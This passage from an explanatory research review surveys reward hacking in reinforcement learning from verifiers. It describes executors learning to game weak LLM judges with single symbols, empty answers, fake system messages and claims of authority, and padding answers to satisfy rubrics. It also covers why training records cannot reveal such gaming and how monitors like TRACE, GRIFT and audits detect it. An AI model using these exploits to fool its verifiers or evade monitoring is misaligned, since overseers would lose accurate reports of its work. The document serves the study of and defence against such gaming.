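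The main measure, the *exploitation rate*, is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the verifier credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. If the executor has gained 100 equally weighted credits and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39%.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
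|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no trend |

Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the newly credited criteria in medicine. According to the panel, executors with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters gave better answers, but their exploitation rate in medicine rose by about the same 25 points.

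This was hard to predict from the agreement figures measured before training. In medicine, the weak verifier had credited a criterion against the panel's majority in only 10.3% of all its judgements. That figure describes ordinary answers, whereas the exploitation rate covers only criteria newly credited during training. The exploitation rate is not the share of all credits that are wrong, and it can count the same criterion several times if the verifier wavers on it.

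The panel can also be wrong. Its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with human experts' marks. The strong verifier scored 80, so some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Requiring all three judges to reject a credit makes the measure more cautious, but it cannot remove errors they share. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each configuration.

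A separate benchmark supports the main result. The researchers tested the medical executors on 1,000 HealthBench cases, with GPT-4.1 marking the answers.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak verifier | HealthBench score, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

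With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then declined. The paper reports a loss of 25% of the gain, but its own figures give about 19%. In this experiment, training too long against a weak verifier lost part of the improvement, but the executor was still clearly better at step 450 than before training.

### Three ways to earn a wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs. They used one language model to write a sentence on why the verifier had failed in each case, and another to sort the sentences into types.

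In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier passed an answer that met only some of them, as in passing "names and addresses" when only names work. The grading instructions required the verifier to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part.

In 34.6% of these cases, the verifier gave credit for something that was not in the answer. It might infer a missing claim from context, or accept a recommendation without the reason the criterion required.

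In the remaining 29.4%, the verifier matched too loosely. It accepted a related idea in place of the right one, or checked only that the answer was on the right topic.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Training mostly produced more of the mistakes the verifiers were already making. This fits the earlier evidence that different models share errors, though the same two models described and sorted all the errors, which may have made the errors look more alike than they were.

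### A warning from the executor's own probabilities

The weak verifier's reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training, so it gave no sign of when to stop. A panel of three frontier models could show when to stop, but running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that needs no judge, which they call the *self-internalization gap*.

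They put the rubric in the executor's instructions, had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and recorded the average log-probability it gave each token (a word or part of a word). Then they removed the rubric and measured the executor's average log-probability for the same answers. The gap is the second average minus the first. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the answers the executor writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

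Such answers are a good target because the executor could already follow a rubric it was shown. Before any training, the panel scored the executor's medical answers at 0.75 when the executor had the rubric and 0.25 when it did not. Training against the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but with the weak one it stopped closing or widened again partway through. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, and the two measures correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. The signal also worked for the larger executors, though it peaked 75 steps early for the 32-billion-parameter model.

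This makes it a promising way to decide when to stop, at least when developers have a rubric and access to the executor's probabilities. But it measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, so if the rubric is wrong, the gap can close steadily while the answers get worse.

### When the rubric leaves something out

This seems to have happened in the medical run with the strong verifier. Using the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained executor's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

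| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the executor met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew to nearly three times their original length, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

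It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead, so few criteria penalise mistakes. An executor can then gain by adding material, since every addition might meet another criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence for this explanation is a correlation. They did not retrain with a different balance of criteria, which would have tested it directly.

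The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions named the five qualities in the table and favoured a short, accurate answer over a long one with several errors. A patient who wanted every possibility listed might judge the answers differently. The fall in factual correctness, which all three judges reported, is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

The same problem complicates the HealthBench result, because that score also comes from a rubric. The strong verifier's executor scored higher on the rubric there, but judges without a rubric rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly lower overall than the original model's, at 4.41 against 4.64. The decline may be smaller because the criteria are better balanced, with about 22% of HealthBench's weight on criteria for avoiding something.

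### Verifier error and incomplete specification

These experiments separate two faults that look identical in the training reward. *Verifier error* means that the verifier misapplies its standard. *Incomplete specification* means that the standard leaves out something that matters, so even a verifier that applies it perfectly will accept bad work. If the verifier passes a patch that loses addresses and the shop's orders go missing, the fault is verifier error if the rubric mentions addresses and incomplete specification if it doesn't.

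Mahmoud and colleagues' two comparisons give a way to distinguish verifier error from incomplete specification. The first tests for verifier error by keeping the rubric and using better judges, while the second tests for incomplete specification by keeping the judges and removing the rubric. Gao and colleagues could measure only verifier error, because they defined the true reward as the larger model's score. They acknowledge that their experiment didn't cover any mismatch between that score and what people really want.

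The remedies also differ, and neither replaces the other. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, judges that did not reason still failed to produce good executors when given a rubric written by the stronger judge, so the better standard did not make up for their applying it badly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the stronger verifier reduced the decline in overall quality, from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science, but could not supply the missing criteria.

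Some omissions are safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only two of them is safe, because any plan that scores higher on those two is at least as good overall. Rewarding it for only one is unsafe, because cleaning that room would then score higher than cleaning the other two. As a rule of thumb, leaving things out is safe if everything omitted matters less, combined, than any single thing included. A medical rubric with dozens of criteria for facts to mention, and very few for whether the answer is true, falls far short of that condition.

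## Which verifier errors a trained executor finds

Training usually exploits only one or two of the many weaknesses a fixed verifier can have. The verifier's overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict which ones, or whether training will exploit any. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an executor on mathematics problems with two versions of a small verifier. A rule-based checker compared each answer with a reference, and the verifier rechecked the answers that the checker rejected. One version of the verifier was an ordinary reasoning model, and the other was the same model after extra training on examples of verification.

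On these harder cases, the extra training raised the share of correct answers that the verifier recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But the executor learned to game the improved verifier, though not the original, by submitting a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. After about 450 rounds, rewards from the improved verifier surged, while rewards from GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent check, later fell steeply. The executor's best average score on a set of mathematics tests was 55.6% with the improved verifier, 57.3% with the original and 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone.

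A verifier's accuracy is usually measured on answers from ordinary attempts at the problems. Those answers are almost never a single symbol, so a verifier can accept every single-symbol answer and lose almost no accuracy. Training an executor against that verifier can then make single-symbol answers common.

### Probing a judge with empty answers

A *static probe* tests for such weaknesses by submitting prepared bad answers to a verifier outside training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues used probes in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) after one of their training runs collapsed. The executor's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, along with the correct answer for comparison. On one set of factual and common-sense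 questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the empty answers 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 less than 1%.

Some newer judges have the same weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one punctuation mark as the answer to 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems, but accepted almost no other empty answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 prepared answers at most 1.5% of the time.

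Probes are easy to run, and their results can guide repairs to the verifier. Zhao and colleagues trained new judges with 20,000 additional examples, each consisting of only the first sentence of an answer, labelled as wrong. The new judges rejected nearly all of the ten empty answers, although none of the ten were in the training data.

In probes by Huang and colleagues, judges that wrote out their reasoning were generally easier to fool than xVerify, which was trained to output only a verdict. When the researchers trained an executor against xVerify, the average reward xVerify gave stayed within 0.004 of the average from the GPT-4o check.

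But a trained executor doesn't necessarily exploit every weakness that a probe finds. The original version of the small verifier accepted symbol-only answers in about 24% of probes, yet the executor never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that their executor was not strong enough to find it. Lyu and colleagues propose an explanation that developers can check before training.

### How to calculate exposure

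An executor can learn to exploit a weakness only if it sometimes produces the right kind of bad answer and the verifier sometimes accepts it. *Exposure* combines the two. It is the number of rewarded responses of a given kind that a developer should expect in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the verifier accepts

Suppose the executor writes 256 responses per step.

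| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 1% | 3% |
| Share accepted | 60% | 30% |
| Exposure | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Pattern B ranks first by exposure, because the executor produces it three times as often as pattern A. A static probe would instead rank A as the more serious weakness, because the verifier accepts it at twice the rate of B.

The same arithmetic suggests that ordinary mistakes can be more dangerous than strange ones. In the shop's case, 10% of the executor's patches repaired names but not addresses, and the tests accepted them all. At 256 patches per step, that is an exposure of 25.6. A trick that always fools the tests but appears in one patch in 10,000 has an exposure of about 0.03.

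### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of exposure using 14 kinds of bad answer, including gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct and text posing as a system message. Their executor, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely produced any of these, so they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some with bad ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the executor so that a kind's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

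They then measured how often each executor produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted it, and recorded the exposures before training began. The main experiment used seven judges and had 36 runs of 300 steps, including three control runs without the bad examples. A run counted as exploited if the share of wrong but accepted answers of one kind rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

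In all 12 runs where this happened, the first pattern the executor exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is a pattern's false-accept rate multiplied by its frequency. That pattern had the highest false-accept rate in only six of the runs and was the executor's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs it ranked first on neither measure.

Bad answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. The researchers therefore did six more runs, each with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs of patterns for which predictions based on exposure differed from those based on one of its two factors. The table shows one run for each pair.

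| Pattern | Share of responses | Share accepted | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Claim of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| | | | | |
| Single symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, at step 40 |
| Stock opening phrase | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| | | | | |
| Claim of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

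In all six runs, the executor exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first. Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. Across the main runs, doubling the exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation started.

Exposure describes the executor at the start, so it does not predict what happens later. In three of the six runs, the other pattern eventually replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. When the researchers repeated two of the main runs with a rule that rejected the pattern exploited first, the executor exploited a different one. The rule delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

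### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues split their problems by difficulty. On hard problems, which the original executor had solved in one or two of eight attempts, 12 of 21 seeded runs ended in exploitation. No runs ended in exploitation on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times out of eight, even for patterns with exposures of up to 9.4.

The likely reason is that group-relative training gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge rejects most of its group. The executor wrote eight answers to each problem. If the judge accepts a share *q* of them, each accepted answer gets a weight of

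√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore carried about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Rejected answers get negative weights, so a pattern becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts answers containing it more often than the other answers in the group. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about two-thirds of all answers, a pattern whose answers are accepted 60% of the time tends to become less common.

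This correction can reverse the order in the earlier example. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of all answers. It accepts answers with pattern A at a rate 40 percentage points above that, and answers with pattern B at a rate 10 points above. Multiplying these differences by how often the executor produces each pattern gives 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, so A should now come first.

Lyu and colleagues tried a refined score that makes this correction. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because patterns on easy problems correctly received low scores. But both scores picked the right pattern in all 12 exploited runs, so the results don't show which to trust when they disagree.

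Exposure and the refined score disagreed in one of the runs with a blocked pattern. The pattern that exposure ranked first never spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for answers in general. The refined score ranked a different pattern first, but that one did not win either.

Because of the seeding, the experiment shows how bad answers compete once the executor produces them, but not how they first appear. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the executor's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. The three control runs showed no exploitation.

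Huang and colleagues used a larger executor and a longer run, and found that these patterns can appear without seeding. Lyu and colleagues used only one small executor, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and looked for patterns that earlier papers had described. A developer cannot calculate the exposure of a pattern that nobody has thought of.

### A shortcut that always passes

In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, a verifier that checks only the labels accepts every accurate list of eastbound trains, so how often this error occurs depends only on how often the executor writes such a list instead of a rule.

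The researchers tested a range of released models on 1,000 puzzles each. Together, the models passed about 500 times by giving a list or something equivalent. GPT-5 nano did so 368 times and the full GPT-5 four times. Some answers were worded as general rules but named particular cars, so they were effectively lists.

As in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, difficulty affected how often models took shortcuts. The harder half of the puzzles produced 458 of the shortcuts and the easier half 40. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. A model has more reason to abandon the search for a rule when the puzzle is hard, and more chances to find the shortcut when it searches for longer.

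Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards take the shortcut. None of the other models they tested did. But such training is not sufficient, because the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 had it and took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, took 13. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI had trained its models.

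Their controlled training experiment is stronger evidence that the verifier can cause the behaviour. The gap between apparent and real reward opened at about step 250 under the label-checking verifier and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. Renaming the trains prevented this because lists no longer passed.

### Seven flaws and four outcomes

Exposure helps identify which bad answers will spread, but a flawed verifier can also hold back learning even if the executor doesn't exploit it. Arunkumar and colleagues compared seven flawed verifiers on their access-control task, including the one whose score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. The table gives the true scores after 150 steps, with two figures where there were two runs. For comparison, the true score was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after training on the exact reward.

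| What the flawed verifier did | True score after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Checked only that the cited features settled the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | Gamed |
| Checked that the right features appeared, but ignored extra ones | 0.692 | Gamed |
| Checked only the decision | 0.714 | Stopped teaching |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time, at random | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted learning |
| Confused related features | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
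| Used a set of rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
| Used a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 | Little or no harm |

The executor gamed the second verifier in the same way as the first, by padding its explanations with extra features, which neither verifier penalised.

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. The verifier that checked only the decision had an error of 0.504, no better than chance. One that confused related features had an error of 0.030, which helps explain why it did so little harm.

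Whether a verifier gives too much or too little credit also matters. The verifier that ignored extra features gave explanations too much credit, and the executor learned to exploit that. The verifier that misread 15% of features had a similar selection error (0.143, compared with 0.132) but gave too little credit on average. Its errors weakened the training signal without rewarding any particular behaviour that the executor could adopt.

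The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program then calculated the score. The result comes from a single run and is weak evidence about judges that decide whether a whole answer is right.

The size of the loss also varied for reasons the researchers could not explain. In the original experiments, the executor lost an average of 0.218 points with the first verifier in the table, compared with exact training. In ten repeat runs with different software and models, it lost between 0.017 and 0.096 points. The researchers ruled out several possible causes, including the precision of the model's weights. The audit is therefore more useful for comparing the risks of different verifiers than for predicting how much quality a run will lose.

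The executor's ability also matters. When one small model started training with a true score of 0.672, it lost only 0.017. After more preparation raised its starting score to 0.764, it lost 0.087 with the same verifier. Like exposure, ability makes gaming depend on both the verifier and the executor.

### Are noisy verifiers good enough?

Some researchers argue that developers can tolerate quite high verifier error rates. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. Suppose a verifier accepts each right answer with probability *t* and each wrong answer with probability *f*. The average reward is then *t* for a right answer and *f* for a wrong one. As long as *t* is larger than *f*, training still favours right answers, and the errors mainly slow it down.

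The argument assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept every wrong answer. The shop's tests accept 95% of correct patches (*t*) and 25% of wrong ones (*f*), so *t* − *f* is 0.70. But they accept all of the wrong patches that repair only names. For those patches *t* − *f* is −0.05, so training would slightly favour them over correct ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems while adding random errors to the verifier. Each time a problem came up in their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for that group of answers with a fixed probability. With error rates of up to 20%, the average final score was within 1 percentage point of training without errors, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, as the 95% confidence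 interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the best score during training was about 8 points lower.

Training tolerates these errors because occasional reversals shrink the average weight without changing its sign. Reversing every result in a group changes the sign of every weight. If this happens with probability *p*, the average weight is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* times its normal size. At an error rate of 20%, the average weight has the correct sign and 60% of its normal size. At 50%, it is zero, so the tests provide no signal.

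Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the true score fell. The researchers state that the random errors in their study do not represent persistent blind spots, so the paper's title is broader than its findings.

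In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using verifiers to which they had deliberately added either random errors or systematic ones (persistent blind spots). The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training. Before training, the models scored about 16% and 21%.

| Verifier's error | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 1.7B |
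|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 93.0 | 85.2 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3 | 69.2 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Systematic rejection of correct answers did little harm, because the models could learn to avoid whatever triggered it. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic acceptance of wrong answers did far more damage than accepting half of them at random.

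The two trigger words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. Models that learned to write "Certainly" usually followed it with ordinary working, much of it correct. Once the verifier accepted nearly everything, these models had little left to learn from, and their accuracy stalled. Models that learned to write "python" gave made-up output from programs they never ran, so the verifier was rewarding a habit that led to wrong answers.

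Egashira and colleagues then trained Olmo against 51 verifiers, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Phrases that were initially common and tended to appear in wrong answers caused collapse. Common phrases that tended to appear in right answers usually made accuracy stall. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers gradually disappeared and did no harm.

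This supports the idea behind exposure, that a blind spot matters only if the executor reaches it. In a related test, one model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as well as it did with a perfect verifier. But exposure doesn't measure how much damage a blind spot will do, which also depends on whether the rewarded behaviour tends to accompany right or wrong work.

A lower initial error rate did not make a verifier safer. One version accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training against it gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model to err consistently in that direction.

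The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different kinds of error. Random errors can still do harm, and an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, misreading each of ten features 15% of the time spoiled about 80% of explanations, and the executor ended below its starting score.

Real verifiers can also fall between the two extremes. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" error occur only 80% of the time, training slowed sharply but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it, probably because correct answers earned the reward more reliably. Language-model judges seem closer to the systematic end. Kohli's panel made nearly the same errors when the question was reworded, so an executor that finds one will probably be rewarded for it again.

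## Why the training record cannot show the gaming, and what audits add

In the experiments described so far, researchers could see the gaming because they could compare the verifier with a better reference, such as exact labels or a stronger judge. A developer who has nothing better than the verifier sees only the *training record*: the tasks, the executor's answers, the verdicts and anything calculated from them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this record cannot, in general, reveal accepted errors. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) They also show how checking some accepted answers can supply the missing information.

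### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Let *p* be the share of answers the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is *p*. If the verifier accepts every right answer, as Moya and colleagues assume, the share of all answers that are right is *p*(1 − *q*).

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
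| Accepted (*p*) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers (*q*) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Right answers, *p*(1 − *q*) | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Accepted errors, *pq* | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The developer sees only the first row, in which the reward has risen by half.

Correctness can increase even when *q* rises. If *q* had risen only to 0.30, the share of right answers would have grown from 0.36 to 0.42, because the verifier was accepting more answers. At any moment, growth in *p* adds right answers at (1 − *q*) times its rate and growth in *q* removes them at *p* times its rate, so correctness falls when the loss exceeds the gain.

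### What makes accepted errors spread

To find out when *q* grows, Moya and colleagues model training as a smooth movement of the executor's parameters in whichever direction raises the average reward fastest. They sort answers into right answers (*G*), accepted errors (*H*) and rejected answers (*N*). For each group, *s* is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which points in the direction that makes the group more likely. As long as all three groups occur, *q* grows exactly when

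(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q* ‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0

The last term describes how accepted errors reinforce themselves. They earn the same reward as right answers, so they influence each update in proportion to their share, *q*. This term is never negative, and it grows with *q* if the directions stay the same.

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, describes a side effect of learning right answers. It is positive when the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. In the shop's case, an executor that learns to handle commas may get better at writing both complete patches and patches that repair only names, and it may improve more at the names-only patches if they are easier to write.

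Leakage can also be negative, meaning that learning right answers favours them over accepted errors. If negative leakage outweighs self-reinforcement, *q* shrinks. Suppose an executor has three possible answers, one from each group, and a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and self-reinforcement is 2*q*, so the accepted error gains on the right answer only if *q* is above one half. In a language model, the answers share parameters, so the threshold can differ and can change during training.

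Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a small simulation that started with *p* at two-thirds. Leakage was −1 and self-reinforcement started at 4*q*, which put the initial threshold at *q* = 0.25. Correctness rose throughout when *q* started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when it started at 0.5.

They then kept the starting *q* at 0.3 and changed only the rejected answers, which changed the leakage. Correctness kept rising when leakage was −3 but soon began to fall when it was +1. Correctness can therefore rise in one run and fall in another, even when both have the same acceptance rate and the same share of errors. A developer cannot calculate the threshold from the training record, because that requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

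### Two worlds with the same record

The impossibility results hold even when the record includes the executor's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. The proof compares two worlds that have the same tasks, verifier, starting model and training method, and differ only in which accepted answers are right.

1. Training starts from the same model in both worlds, so the records begin the same.
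2. If the records match up to some step, the executor receives the same next task. With the same random draws, it also writes the same answer.
3. The verdict depends only on the task and the answer, so it is the same too, and training makes the same update.
4. The records therefore still match after that step, and they continue to match however long training lasts.

Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions from this.

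*Detection* means determining whether any accepted answers are wrong. Suppose two worlds are equally likely to produce any given training record, but every accepted answer is right in the first and some are wrong in the second. A monitor that reads only the record will raise an alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate in the first.

*Identification* means determining which accepted answers are wrong, and it fails even if the developer knows that some are. Suppose one world has both right and wrong accepted answers, and a second world has their labels swapped. A monitor judges each answer the same way in both worlds, so its judgement must be wrong in one of them. Deciding partly at random does not remove the problem, as with the two indistinguishable patches discussed earlier.

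*Selective control* means making accepted errors rarer without making right answers rarer. This might not require identifying every error, but an adjustment based on the record changes the executor in the same way in both swapped worlds. If it makes accepted errors rarer in one world, it therefore makes right answers rarer in the other.

The third result covers common safeguards, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how far the executor moves but does not ensure that it moves towards right answers. Moya and colleagues also simulated a penalty on the size of the reward gradient. Without it, training achieved selective control at every recorded moment under one set of labels and never under the swapped set. With the strongest penalty, training never achieved selective control under the first set and achieved it less than a quarter of the time under the second.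 Adjusting the penalty changed which set of labels gave the better result, but the training record could not show which set was the real one.

### How demanding the assumptions are

The results depend on the assumptions that the developer has no information about correctness beyond the verdicts and that any accepted answer could be right or wrong.

The second assumption is often too pessimistic. In the shop's case, swapping the labels would mean that complete patches are wrong and names-only patches are right. Anyone who has read the owner's request can rule that out, and once they do, the proofs about identification and control no longer apply as they stand.

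The detection result is harder to avoid, because it requires only the possibility that every accepted answer is right. Some shops may have no addresses with commas, so a names-only patch would lose nothing there. If the training record has no information about the shop's addresses, it cannot show whether such a patch is good enough.

Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor may succeed on a particular task, but their theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible set of labels. Allowing the verifier to reject some right answers doesn't help the monitor either, because it only adds to the possible worlds.

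Part of the training record can be informative to someone who knows what gaming looks like. In two of Arunkumar and colleagues' runs against a flawed verifier, the executor padded its explanations until they cited an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features. These feature counts set the two runs apart from most others, although their word counts looked ordinary. The researchers had predicted this padding before the runs. Someone without their knowledge of the task could have mistaken the extra features for more thorough explanations.

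### Why some warning signals still work

Training an executor against a monitor of its reasoning can remove the signs of gaming without stopping the gaming. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces TRACE, which measures how early in its reasoning an executor can earn the reward. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the executor answer immediately and records the average reward. An executor that has copied a leaked answer can earn the reward almost at once, while one that is solving the problem usually needs most of its reasoning.

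In one test, the correct answers to mathematics problems appeared in the prompts, disguised as problem numbers. TRACE detected gamed answers with an F1 score close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. Two simpler measures, the length of the reasoning and the distance from the starting model, changed in much the same way whether or not the executor was gaming.

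TRACE uses only the executor and the verifier's rewards, so the detection theorem applies to it. It would give the same result if the quick answer were legitimate. It works because it also assumes that gaming takes less reasoning than solving the task and that the starting model does not game. The first assumption might fail for the shop, since a names-only patch may take almost as much reasoning as a complete one. The second fails if the executor learned an exploit before this stage of training.

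Another method, GRIFT, adds a few labels. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, calculated how training on each answer would change the executor's parameters, then sorted the answers into two clusters. The record was enough to form the clusters but not to show which one contained the gaming. An expert decides that by inspecting 16 answers from each cluster, though the experiments used a strong language model instead.

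GRIFT in effect audits 32 answers and uses clustering to extend the results to all the others. Its F1 scores were about 80% on logic questions and programming problems, compared with about 60% for TRACE. It became less accurate once more than 90% of the answers were gamed, because the clustering algorithm tends to form clusters of similar size.

Mahmoud and colleagues' warning signal, which is based on the executor's own probabilities, also assumes that answers written with the rubric in view are better.

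Developers can also add a second check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on software tasks in which a model examined every submission that had passed the tests. Submissions that it judged to have successfully gamed the tests earned no reward. The developers also looked for nearly identical patches that had received different grades.

The extra judge has information that the tests lack, so it can catch errors they miss. But because its verdict affects the reward, it becomes part of the verifier. The theorems then apply to the tests and the judge together, and an error that both accept stays hidden.

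### What an audit adds

An *audit* checks whether a particular accepted answer is correct. If an auditor runs a names-only patch on the shop's real orders, the result will depend on whether any addresses contain commas. The two worlds then produce different evidence, so the developer can rule one out. An audit before training, as in Arunkumar and colleagues' work, can test the verifier only on mistakes somebody thought to include, whereas an audit during training examines what the executor is currently producing.

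The simplest use of audits is to estimate *q*. If 15 of 100 randomly chosen accepted patches turn out to be wrong, the true share of wrong patches is probably between 9% and 23%. The developer already knows *p*, so can also estimate correctness. In the example at the start of this section, 100 audits at each stage would find about 10 errors early on and about 50 later, which is enough to reveal the problem even though the reward has risen.

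Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training. From the audited errors, they estimate which parameter change would make accepted errors more likely, then change the executor's parameters in the opposite direction. This could also make correct answers less likely, because correct answers and accepted errors depend on the same parameters.

To prevent this, *projected audit correction* removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so if the correction leaves the growth of *p* unchanged, any share it takes from accepted wrong answers must go to accepted right ones.

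Suppose the next update would raise acceptance by 2 percentage points, 1.5 from accepted errors and 0.5 from right answers. If a correction shifts 2 points from accepted errors to right answers, accepted errors would instead fall by 0.5 points and right answers would rise by 2.5. With a correction of only 1 point, accepted errors would still grow, but more slowly.

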